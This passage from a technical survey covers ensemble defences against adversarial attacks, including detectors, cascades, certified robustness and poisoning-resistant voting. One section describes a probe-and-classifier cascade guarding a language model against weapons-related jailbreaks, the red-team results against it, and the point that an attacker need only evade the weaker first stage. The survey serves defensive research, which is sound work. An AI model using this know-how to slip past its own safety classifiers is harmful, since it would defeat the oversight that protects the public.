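The one-and-a-half-class system of Biggio and colleagues combines three classifiers: an ordinary two-class SVM, a one-class SVM trained on legitimate inputs, and a one-class SVM trained on malicious inputs. Each gives the input a score. Another one-class SVM, trained only on the scores of legitimate inputs, combines the three scores.

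The combiner stores the scores of some legitimate training inputs as points in three dimensions. For a new input with scores z, it compares z with each stored point zᵢ by calculating

exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²)

where ‖z − zᵢ‖ is the distance between the two points and γ determines how quickly the result falls as they move apart. If γ is 1, the result is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.02 at a distance of 2 and 0.0001 at a distance of 3. The combiner adds up these values, giving some stored points more weight than others, and flags the input if the total is too low.

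An attacker therefore gains nothing by pushing one member's score far past the legitimate range. Under averaging, an extremely legitimate-looking score can outweigh the other members, but this combiner flags the input because the set of scores is unusual. The system has no separate reject option, so it treats unfamiliar inputs as malicious.

Biggio and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 emails, using 500 words as features, and on 2,000 PDF files, using the counts of 114 keywords. The attacker could change words in the emails but could only add keywords to the PDFs, because removing content might break the file. An attacker with full knowledge used the gradient of the whole system, including the combiner. An attacker with limited knowledge queried the system for labels on a separate sample, a fifth as large as the real training set, and trained a surrogate on it. The researchers averaged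 the detection rate over all false positive rates up to 1 percent, so every classifier faced the same limit.

Without an attack, the combined system detected spam about as well as the two-class SVM, while the one-class SVMs detected very little. As the attacker changed more words, the two-class SVM's performance dropped sharply and the combined system's declined more slowly, whether the attacker had full or limited knowledge.

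On PDFs, the combined system performed slightly worse than the two-class SVM when there was no attack, but better than any of its members under attack. Once the attack added enough keywords, even the one-class SVMs outperformed the two-class SVM.

However, the attack may have been too weak. The combiner's gradient contains the same exponential factor as its score, so it is close to zero when an input's scores are far from all the stored points. An earlier version of the attack also steered toward areas with many legitimate examples. Biggio and colleagues replaced that step with searches from several starting points, which they expected to have a similar effect. Later work on neural networks shows that a search can easily get stuck on this kind of classifier.

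The experiments use a single combination rule, so they do not test Biggio and Roli's warning that bad combination can worsen security.

Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2020) applied the design to image forensics in *Improving the security of image manipulation detection through one-and-a-half-class multiple classification*. Their detectors check images for resizing, smoothing and contrast enhancement. The paper reports better security than a two-class detector against attackers with full knowledge, with a negligible loss of performance when there is no attack. Barni and colleagues found the two one-class members difficult to train and had to develop a careful training procedure.

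### Rejection inside neural networks

The iCub is a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects people show it. A neural network trained in advance turns each picture into 4,096 features, and a simpler classifier uses them to name the object. The robot can quickly retrain this classifier when a person corrects it, but lacks the computing power to retrain the network.

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, gave the robot one SVM per object, each with a score that fades with distance from the training examples. If no SVM gives a positive score, the robot rejects the picture and can ask a person what it shows. They distinguish two kinds of successful attack:

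- A blind-spot attack moves the picture's features into a region that the classifier assigns to the wrong object but that contains few training examples. Rejection can catch it.
- An indistinguishable attack gives the picture the same kind of features as real pictures of another object. No change to the simpler classifier can catch it without also rejecting those real pictures.

After causing an error, the attackers kept increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong object, which moved the pictures out of the blind spots and among the real examples. In most tests, rejection made accuracy fall more slowly as the permitted change to the pictures grew. With small changes, accuracy rose, apparently because each rejection counted as correct. Larger changes brought the features close to those of another object, and rejection stopped working. Stricter thresholds improved security but also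 rejected more of the ordinary pictures.

Much of the problem comes from the network that produces the features. Melis and colleagues altered images by a Euclidean distance of 10 in pixel space. A random change of this size moved the features by 0.022 on average, while an adversarial change moved them by 2.386, more than a hundred times as far. An attacker can therefore cross the empty regions with a change that people hardly notice.

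Deep neural rejection is meant to detect such attacks earlier in the network. By the final layer, an altered picture of a cat may have the features of a dog, but its features in earlier layers may still be unusual for a dog. In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues trained an SVM on each of three layers and another SVM to combine their scores. The system rejects an image if the combined score for every class is below a threshold.

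They tested it on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with an attack that searched for altered images the system would misclassify without rejecting. They set the thresholds to reject 10 percent of ordinary images and counted every rejection of an altered image as correct. The three-layer system and a version that used only the final layer both withstood attacks better than an undefended network, and the three-layer system did slightly better than the final-layer version.

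At some attack strengths, the three-layer system rejected fewer altered images than the final-layer version but correctly labelled more of those it accepted, so its advantage did not come only from rejecting more. Both systems failed when the changes were large enough that the altered images resembled the training examples in the layers each system used.

Comparing each image with thousands of stored examples also takes time. FADER, by Crecchi and colleagues, replaces the SVMs with small networks that learn a limited number of reference points. On CIFAR-10, this cut the number of stored points from more than 5,000 to 100 in the final-layer version, and from about 25,600 to about 1,000 in the three-layer version. Robustness stayed about the same, but the three-layer version's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.3 to 89.2 percent.

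### A stronger attack on deep neural rejection

When Crecchi and colleagues attacked deep neural rejection, the search often got stuck among rejected images, where the gradients were close to zero. So they calculated the gradient with a smaller γ, which makes the scores fall more slowly with distance. At a distance of 3, reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 raises the exponential term from 0.0001 to 0.41. The attacker can then follow the smoother gradient and test the result on the real system.

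*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents checks for such problems. One removes the limit on the size of the change. The attacker could then replace the image with one from another class, so an attack that still fails must be searching badly. Another tests whether the search was still making progress when it stopped.

They applied these checks to the original attack on deep neural rejection, using 100 images, and found that the search had stopped too early on all of them. Even without a limit, it failed on all ten images they tried. When they ran the search for longer and changed its objective to keep it from getting trapped among rejected images, the system's robust accuracy fell from 75 to 3 percent. Sotgiu and three other developers of the defence helped carry out the new test.

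An existing attack that adjusts its step size automatically did about as well, leaving 2 percent, but it left 20 percent when run with a different objective. That objective divides by a difference between class scores, and this system gives every class nearly the same score far from the training data. A designer who had tried only this version would have greatly overestimated the defence.

The drop to 3 percent undermines the earlier comparison between three layers and one, because a search that stops too early cannot reliably show which system is harder to evade. It also casts some doubt on the robot's rejection method and the one-and-a-half-class system, whose scores fade in the same way. Pintor and colleagues did not test those systems, and a result on one image classifier may not carry over to emails or PDFs.

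### Attacks that resemble legitimate data

Some attacks leave nothing unusual to detect, so a better search cannot fully explain why rejection fails. If a malicious file has the same features as a legitimate one, each ensemble member votes the same way on both, and both are the same distance from the training data. The system must therefore accept both or reject both.

Adding members that use the same features does not change this. The remedy for the PDF attack that hid a malicious file in compressed data was to unpack the data before calculating the features. Melis and colleagues likewise conclude that the robot needs features that change less when someone slightly alters a picture, which would require retraining the network.

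Features that an attacker cannot change without breaking the attack are especially useful. In the one-and-a-half-class experiment, the attacker could add keywords to a PDF but could not remove any. A malicious file that needed a keyword rarely found in legitimate files would therefore stay unusual no matter how much ordinary content the attacker added. Smutz and Stavrou advise designers to choose features that malware itself produces rather than rely on ones that are merely common in current attacks.

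## Cascades and the robustness guarantees they break

Most of the ensembles described so far run every member on every input. In a cascade, the output of one member determines whether the system runs another, so many inputs never reach the more computationally intensive members. This reduces total computation, but it also gives attackers some control over which member classifies their inputs.

### Filtering cascades

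In a filtering cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens every input and passes only the ones it flags to a more compute-intensive classifier, which makes the final decision. The cascade therefore flags an input only if both classifiers do (the all-flag rule), so an attacker needs to evade only the weaker one.

Designers make the lightweight first classifier flag generously, because the second classifier checks only the inputs that the first one flags. Suppose the second classifier catches 95 percent of malicious inputs and flags 0.1 percent of legitimate ones. At the same false positive rate, the first classifier might catch only 70 percent of malicious inputs, and the cascade could then catch no more than 70 percent. If the first classifier instead flags 10 percent of legitimate inputs and catches 99 percent of malicious ones, the cascade catches at least 94 percent. Its false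 positive rate is still at most 0.1 percent, because it blocks an input only if the second classifier also flags it.

A cascade could also block everything its lightweight first classifier flags and pass the rest to the second. This would be the any-flag rule, but it would save very little computing, since most inputs are legitimate and would go through both classifiers.

### A cascade that guards a language model

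*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filtering cascade that Anthropic developed for its Claude language models. The cascade is meant to stop jailbreaks that draw out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's older system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic replaced both with an exchange classifier, a fine-tuned language model that reads the prompt and the answer together while the guarded model is still writing. The exchange classifier was more robust but took 50 percent more compute to run.

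The next design put a smaller language model, which used about a third as much compute, in front of an updated exchange classifier. The small model passed about 10 percent of traffic to the larger classifier. Average compute was therefore 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 times that of running the larger classifier on everything. The small model accounted for 77 percent of this total, so any large further saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

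The final system instead uses a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations, numbers the model already produces as it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

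The probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but each training exchange has only one label, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The training method therefore gives the most weight to the passages the probe scores as most suspicious, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. The method also averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, because a single token can get a high score by chance.

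If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the larger classifier and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This differs slightly from a plain all-flag rule. Once the probe has passed an exchange to the larger classifier, a high score from either one can make up for a lower score from the other. But the larger classifier never runs on an exchange that the probe scores below the threshold.

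### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

The researchers compared several pairs of members on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, with every pair set to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in a public collection. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the small and large language models helped much less, although that pair costs more to run.

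The likely reason is that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their rankings of the jailbreak attempts were less similar than those of the two language models, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. The probe uses the guarded model's internal state, while the other two are separate models that read the text.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair using the same attempts as in the comparison, which could exaggerate the benefit. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier. A more serious limitation is that nobody designed these attacks against the pair.

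They also paid people to attack each complete system. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The table gives computing costs relative to the older system:

| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
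| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier and used about 40 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Some of this saving came from changes other than the cascade design. In the cascade of two language models, for example, the updated larger classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself.

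The evidence of better robustness is weaker. At the rate found for the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The test questions and rewards also changed between some of the trials. But in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model.

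### Cascades of certified classifiers

Other cascades come with claimed proofs of robustness. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers that can certify some of their own predictions, and combined them in cascades to certify predictions on more images.

Each member of a cascade gives a label and checks whether it can certify that label against every change to the input up to a stated limit. The cascade runs its members in order and returns the first certified label. If no member can certify its label, the cascade returns the last member's label without a certificate.

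When a cascade uses a member's certified answer, it reports the same guarantee for its own output. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that this guarantee can be false even if every member's certificates are correct. A certificate shows that one member will give the same label to every permitted altered version of the input, but the cascade may not use that member's answer for all of those versions.

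Their counterexample needs only two members. Suppose, for example, that each input is a single number, the attacker can change it by up to 1, and a malicious input has the value 0. Member A labels everything above −0.5 legitimate, and member B labels everything below 1.5 malicious.

- At 0, A gives the wrong label but cannot certify it, because A's decision boundary is only 0.5 away. B gives the correct label and certifies it, because B's boundary is 1.5 away. The cascade answers "malicious" and claims a certificate.
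- The attacker raises the value to 0.8. A is now 1.3 from its boundary, so it certifies the label "legitimate". The cascade accepts this answer and never consults B, which would still have given the correct label.

A's certificate at 0.8 is correct because A labels everything within 1 of that value as legitimate. That range includes the original input at 0, which A already misclassified.

### Two ways to fail

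Suppose a cascade labels an unaltered input correctly, using a certificate from some member M. An attacker then makes a permitted change, and the cascade gives a wrong label. That label cannot have come from M, because M's certificate guarantees that its prediction stays the same under any permitted change. Another member must have supplied the wrong label, either with a certificate or as the uncertified fallback.

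If the other member certified the wrong label, its certificate covers every input within the limit of the altered one, including the original, so it must have mislabelled the original too. That member may come before M in the sequence, as A does in the example, or after M, if the change prevents every earlier member, including M, from certifying an answer.

If no member could certify an answer, the wrong label came from the last member. This can happen even if every member labels the original correctly. Suppose the first member labels everything below 1.5 malicious, and the last labels everything below 0.5 malicious. At 0, both are right and the first certifies its answer. At 0.8, the first is still right but is only 0.7 from its boundary, too close to certify. The last is only 0.3 from its boundary and cannot certify either, but the cascade uses its label, "legitimate".

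Rejection prevents this kind of failure. If the cascade rejects every input that no member can certify, the attacker in the second example gets a rejection instead of a wrong label. Wong and colleagues' procedure returns "no certificate" for such inputs instead of falling back on the last member.

Rejection does not help in the first example, because A certifies its wrong answer. A cascade that rejects uncertified inputs will not accept a wrong label for an altered input if all its members label the original correctly, since none of them can then certify a different label for the altered version. But a designer has to run all the members to check that they agree, which gives up the cascade's savings.

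*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) analyses a cascade whose members can abstain. It groups inputs by the first member that does not abstain, adds up the risk of an error at each stage, and chooses enough stages to keep the total below a set limit. This bounds the overall error rate but does not provide a certificate for a particular input.

### Attacks on certified cascades

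Mangal and colleagues attacked 15 cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained, each with two to seven members. Their attack targets the last member and any earlier member that mislabels the original image. It searches for a change to the image that stops every member before the target from certifying an answer and makes the target certify its wrong label. If the target is the last member, it only has to give a wrong label, whether or not it certifies it.

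The attack worked on between 2.7 and 88.9 percent of the images that each cascade had labelled correctly and claimed to certify. The table shows four of the cascades, with limits on the change to each pixel on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Images and limit | Best member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 58.0% | 65.5% | 9.7% |
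| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |

In the first row, a designer who used the cascade in place of its best member would lose at least 84 percentage points of robust accuracy. (The abstract gives the cascade's claim as 97 percent, but the detailed results give 96.33.)

The paper says that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best member, but its results show this for only seven of the 15 cascades. The other eight, including both CIFAR-10 cascades in the table, had higher accuracy under attack than their best member's certified accuracy. A stronger attack might reverse some of these results, because most of the attacks used a rough substitute for the certificate calculations to save time. When the researchers used the real calculations against one digit cascade, its accuracy fell from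 7.7 to 4.9 percent.

The digit cascades probably did so badly because of how Wong and colleagues trained them. Each later member was trained only on images that the earlier ones could not certify, so later members may have been unreliable on ordinary digits. An attacker then only had to stop the first member from certifying an image, and a less reliable member would answer.

For the nine cascades with limits on each pixel, rejecting uncertified images would have lost few correct answers, because the uncertified fallback gave the correct label for at most 0.4 percent of unaltered images. The paper does not report how many of the successful attacks used the fallback, so it is unclear how much rejection would have restored robustness.

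### Votes that keep the guarantee

Mangal and colleagues also give a voting rule that preserves certificates. The ensemble chooses the label with the most votes, and certifies it only if

certified votes for the label > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one other label

A member that has certified its label will keep the same vote under any permitted change. For the ensemble's prediction to be guaranteed, the winning label must stay ahead even if every uncertified member votes for its strongest rival.

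With only two classes, this is the condition Jonas and Evans used, which requires more than half of the members to be certified. With more classes, fewer can be enough. If two of five members certify "cat" and the others certify "dog", "frog" and "horse", "cat" wins with two votes to one for each of the other classes, and no permitted change can alter any of the five votes.

In a thought experiment, three members can each certify the correct label for 50 of 100 images. If exactly two of them certify each of the first 75 images, the vote is certified on 75 percent. If instead all three certify the same 25 images and each certifies a different 25 of the rest, the vote is certified on only 25 percent.

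The rule never beat the best member in the paper's experiments. The members from Wong and colleagues' cascades had almost no certified images in common. One equally weighted vote on handwritten digits certified 0.01 percent of images, while its best member certified 95.5 percent. When the researchers learned the weights from data, nearly all the weight usually went to one member, so the vote performed no better than that member alone.

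Three networks trained separately on all the data, with different random starting points, overlapped too much for an equal vote to help. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 2/255, the vote certified 43.5 percent of images, compared with 46.4 percent for the best single network. Voting can also provide certificates against poisoning, but those depend on how the training data is divided among the members.

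### Randomised smoothing

Another way to keep the guarantee is to certify the whole ensemble as a single classifier. Randomised smoothing does this by adding random noise to an input many times, classifying each noisy copy, and choosing the most common label. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and the chosen label has a probability of at least p > 1/2, the certified radius in straight-line distance is

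R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.42 if p is 80 percent, 0.64 if p is 90 percent, and 1.16 if p is 99 percent. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so it uses a lower bound on p and rejects the input if that bound is not above one half. The certificate then holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

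The formula works for any classifier, including an ensemble with any combination rule, as long as every noisy copy goes through the whole ensemble. Even a cascade can then keep its guarantee, because the probability p includes every case in which the noise changes which member provides the output.

### Why averaging increases the certified radius

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, average the members' scores for each noisy copy before choosing a label. Noise moves each member's score up and down, but not always in the same direction, so the average varies less. If the effects of the noise on any two of k members have correlation ζ, averaging multiplies the variance by

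(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

For example, suppose the correct class's lead under noise is normally distributed with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1. A single member chooses the correct class for 84 percent of noisy copies, and its certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.5. With ten members and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 0.55, so the ensemble is right on 91 percent of the copies and the radius rises to 0.67.

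Reducing variation helps only if the members favour the correct class on average. If they favour a wrong class, it makes the ensemble choose that class more consistently.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten networks trained on noisy images had an average certified radius of 0.648, compared with 0.535 for one network. The gain was smaller for networks trained on attacks as well as noise, from 0.707 to 0.730. Adding attacks to the training helped more than adding networks, since one network trained on both had a larger radius than ten trained on noise alone.

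An ensemble can still be a good use of computation. Three small networks trained with noise outperformed one large network with about twice their combined number of parameters. For the same total computation, adding members to the ensemble helped more than classifying more noisy copies with a single network, except at very large radii.

Horváth and colleagues also use a cascade to save time. For each noisy copy, the system runs the members in a fixed order and stops if the first few agree. In an ensemble of ten, stopping after two members agreed made certification 3.25 times faster and kept 81 percent of the improvement in average radius. Stopping after five agreed made it 1.6 times faster with no measurable loss. The guarantee remains valid because it covers the whole procedure, including the decision to stop.

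### Margins and gradients

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, study what else makes an average more robust. Let m be the ensemble's average margin, the amount by which the correct class leads a wrong one, and let g be the length of the gradient of that margin. If β limits how quickly each member's gradients can change, the wrong class cannot win within a radius r when

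g ≤ m/r − βr

If g is greater than m/r + βr, the ensemble is not robust at that radius. If g is between these two values, the theorem doesn't determine whether the ensemble is robust. Yang and colleagues describe large margins and diverse gradients as necessary and sufficient for certified robustness, but the necessary condition and the sufficient condition are the same only when β is 0.

In that case the radius is m/g. Suppose three members each have a margin of 0.3 and a gradient of length 1, so each alone has a radius of 0.3. If their gradients are perpendicular, the average gradient is 0.58 long and the ensemble's radius is 0.52. For ordinary neural networks, β is usually too large for the theorem to be useful, but averaging a network's scores over random noise limits β to 2/σ².

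Yang and colleagues therefore add two terms to the training loss, one to increase margins and one to make the models' gradients more diverse. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.5, a single model had a certified accuracy of 21.9 percent, and a plain average of three models had 24.2 percent. Three models trained with the added terms reached 30.3 percent.

Horváth and colleagues reached 30.4 percent at the same radius with ten networks and no diversity training, and 28.0 percent with one network. The two groups used different experimental settings, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that training a single network carefully can provide much of the gain.

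### Cost and later designs

Averaging an ensemble under noise multiplies an already large amount of computation. Horváth and colleagues normally used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, so ten members require a million predictions unless the system stops early. To reduce this computation, *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) gives a single network several output branches, which act as the members.

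Other work focuses on the weights. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020) introduced SWEEN, which smooths a weighted average of several models. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) extends the variance analysis to members trained by different methods and uses it to calculate the weights.

In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) train five networks with different amounts of noise. One version gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy. Another uses the geometric median, the set of class probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' outputs, which limits the influence of one extreme member. The design also uses noise to hide gradients from attackers, but its certificate does not depend on that.

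With σ = 1, the weighted version had a certified accuracy of 20 percent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1, against 16 percent for SWEEN and 11 percent for a single network. It took 162 seconds to process 10,000 images, about as long as SWEEN and five times as long as the single network.

However, the single network is a weak baseline. Sadig and colleagues report at most 25 percent certified accuracy for any version of CEAR on CIFAR-10 at this radius. Horváth and colleagues had already reached 37.2 percent with one network trained on attacks.

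## Voting among members trained on separate data to resist poisoning

The certificates in the previous section cover changes to an input at test time. An ensemble can also provide certificates against poisoning if its designer controls which examples each member is trained on. If a poisoned example affects only a few members, the others can outvote them.

### Bagging and outliers

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) argued in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier. Earlier work had found that bagging can reduce the influence of outliers, especially if the system draws the most unusual examples less often. Biggio and colleagues tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and a web-based intrusion detector, and called the results preliminary but very promising.

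Ordinary bagging does not reduce the average share of poisoned examples in the members' training data. If each member's sample is as large as the training set, a given example appears in about 63 percent of the samples. With five poisoned examples, more than 99 percent of the members train on at least one.

Drawing outliers less often helps much more. If the system draws the five poisoned examples a tenth as often as the rest, each ends up in the training data of about 10 percent of the members, and about 61 percent train on none of them. But the system has to recognise the poisoned examples as unusual, and an attacker who knows this can choose examples that look ordinary.

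### One example, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts and trains one member on each. A hash function, which is a fixed calculation on the example, determines which part an example goes to. For images, the function divides the sum of the pixel values by the number of members and returns the remainder. The ensemble predicts the class that gets the most votes from its members.

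Inserting or deleting one training example changes only one member's training data, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 50 members vote 33 to 12 for "cat" over "dog", with five votes for other classes. The most damaging poisoned example turns a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which cuts the lead by two. After ten such examples "cat" still leads by 23 to 22, and an eleventh would reverse the result. The decision therefore survives any ten insertions or deletions. In general, the number of insertions or deletions the ensemble tolerates is half the winner's lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties.

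Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may go to a different part. The same vote is therefore safe against only five altered examples. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and chooses which members to poison.

The hash must not depend on the rest of the data. If the designer assigned examples to parts in rotation, inserting one at the front would move all the others to different parts. Training on the same data must also give the same result every time, so Levine and Feizi sort each part before training and fix the random seeds.

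Overlap between the members' training data weakens the guarantee. If each example reaches five of the 50 members, one poisoned example can cut the lead by ten, so a lead of 21 guarantees safety against only two poisoned examples. With ordinary bagging, each example reaches about 32 of the 50 members. One poisoned example could then overturn even a unanimous vote, so there is no guarantee under this argument, though the bagged ensemble may still resist many real attacks.

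### The price in accuracy

More members mean more votes for an attacker to change, but each member then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that the ensemble provably withstands on at least half of the test images:

| Data | Members | Training images per member | Average member's accuracy | Ensemble's accuracy without poisoning | Changes withstood |
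|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits can be learned from a few dozen images, so splitting the data lowers accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10 the drop is severe, from 95 percent for the undefended network in Grefenstette and colleagues' experiments to 70 percent for the ensemble of 50. On half of the test images, the ensemble withstands nine changes to a training set of 50,000 images. An ensemble of 50 can never guarantee safety against more than 25 changes, so it offers no guarantee against an attacker who supplies one training image in a thousand, or 50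 images.

Training takes little computation because each image is used to train only one network. Training all 50 CIFAR-10 networks took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor. Classifying an input, however, requires running all 50.

### A certificate for bagging with small samples

Bagging can have a useful certificate against poisoning if each member trains on only a tiny random sample. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the ensemble as if it contained a member for every possible sample. If an attacker alters r of the n training examples, a member that draws s examples at random avoids all the altered ones with probability (1 − r/n)ˢ.

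Let L be the winner's lead over the runner-up, as a share of all the votes. In the worst case, every affected member switches from the winner to the runner-up. The decision is therefore safe as long as

2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)ˢ] < L

With 60,000 training images, 30 images per member and a lead of 70 percentage points, the ensemble withstands 855 altered images. If each member draws 60,000 images, a single altered image can appear in the training sets of 63 percent of the members and cut the lead by 126 points, more than the maximum possible lead of 100. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the members learn.

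Training a member on every possible sample is infeasible, so the vote shares were estimated from 1,000 trained members. The certificates for the whole test set all hold simultaneously with 99.9 percent confidence. When each member was trained on 100 images of digits, the ensemble's certified accuracy was 91.1 percent against 100 poisoned examples.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report that training members on separate parts of the data generally gives better certificates than training them on random samples. On CIFAR-10, separate parts certify more than 46 percent of images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34 percent against 20, compared with below 40 and 25 percent for random samples. They also point out that random samples carry a risk of false certificates, absent with separate parts,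 that accumulates as a deployed system classifies more inputs.

Their comparison applies to an attacker who inserts examples. An altered example counts as two changes under Levine and Feizi's method but one under Jia and colleagues' certificate for bagging. For 100 altered digit images, the 1,200-member ensemble trained on separate data has a certified accuracy of 86.5 percent, compared with 91.1 percent for bagging. The better method may therefore depend on whether the attacker can alter existing examples.

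### Finite aggregation

Wang and colleagues improved the guarantee while letting members' training data overlap. Their method, finite aggregation, multiplies the number of members by d and gives each example to d of them. Each example still goes to the same share of members, and each member still trains on the same amount of data.

The certificate improves because the members that share an example may not all vote for the winner. With separate data, the certificate must allow for every poisoned example moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up. With overlap, it can be based on the actual votes of the members that each example could affect. The attacker gains nothing by changing a vote already cast for the runner-up, and changing a vote for another class can reduce the lead by only one.

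Suppose d is 4, so the earlier ensemble grows to 200 members. They vote 132 to 48, a lead of 84, with 20 votes for other classes. If a poisoned example can reach four members that all vote for the winner, it can cut the lead by eight, and the decision again survives ten poisoned examples. In the most favourable arrangement, no example can cut the lead by more than six, and the decision survives at least 13.

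With each network trained on one-fiftieth of the data and d set to 32, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 10 poisoned examples rose from 46.4 to 50.3 percent. Accuracy without poisoning stayed at about 70 percent. This required 1,600 networks instead of 50, and about 32 times as much computing for both training and classification.

### A run-off between two classes

In a vote among many classes, members that choose neither of the top two do little to protect the winner. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the top two classes from the first vote, in which every member votes for the one it scores higher.

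Suppose the first-round votes are 22 for "cat", 15 for "dog", 7 for "frog" and 6 for "horse". In a plain vote, the lead of 7 withstands three poisoned examples. Now suppose there is a run-off, and 11 of the 13 members that voted for "frog" or "horse" rank "cat" above "dog". "Cat" then wins 33 to 17, and reversing that result takes at least eight poisoned examples.

The certificate must also cover other ways to change the outcome:

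- The attacker could knock "cat" out in the first round by moving two other classes ahead of it. In the example this also takes at least eight poisoned examples.
- The attacker could replace "dog" in the run-off with a class that does better against "cat". This is no easier here if "cat" beats "frog" and "horse" by at least 16 votes in a direct contest.

The decision is therefore safe against at least seven poisoned examples instead of three. A run-off cannot help an ordinary spam or malware detector, because it has only two classes and every member already votes for one of them.

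The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each member sees a fiftieth of the data:

| Method | Networks trained | Against 5 poisoned examples | Against 10 | Against 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts, plain vote | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Finite aggregation | 800 | 60.6% | 48.9% | 19.9% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 800 | 61.7% | 51.2% | 22.1% |
| Separate parts, 16 networks averaged on each, with run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 27.5% |

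The last method trains 16 networks on the same part and averages their scores to make each part's vote more reliable. With this split of the data, it makes better use of 800 networks than finite aggregation does. When each member saw a 250th of the data, finite aggregation with a run-off did slightly better in some tests and slightly worse in others.

Rezaei and colleagues report a much larger gain from 32 networks on each part, with a certified accuracy of 47.6 percent against 20 poisoned examples. This result needs confirmation, because going from 16 to 32 networks changed certified accuracy by less than half a point on traffic signs divided into the same number of parts. The paper's claim of improvements up to 27 percent depends on this one setting, and most of that gain cannot come from the run-off, which added at most 3.7 points to ensembles of this type.

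The run-off alone is still an improvement, and with separate data and one network per part, it needs no extra training. Against 15 or more poisoned examples, it beat a version of finite aggregation that used 32 times as many networks. When no data is poisoned, it slightly lowers accuracy, because members that do not recognise the object also vote in the final round.

### One attack on many inputs

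All these certified accuracies are calculated as if the attacker could choose different poisoned examples for every test image, but a real attacker poisons the training set once. If the attacker can change the decision on either of two images but not on both at once, neither image is certified, even though one decision is sure to stay the same. For a single poisoned example on CIFAR-10, with 50 members trained on separate data, Wang and colleagues calculated that 67.9 percent of images were certified individually, while overall accuracy could not fall below 68.8 percent.

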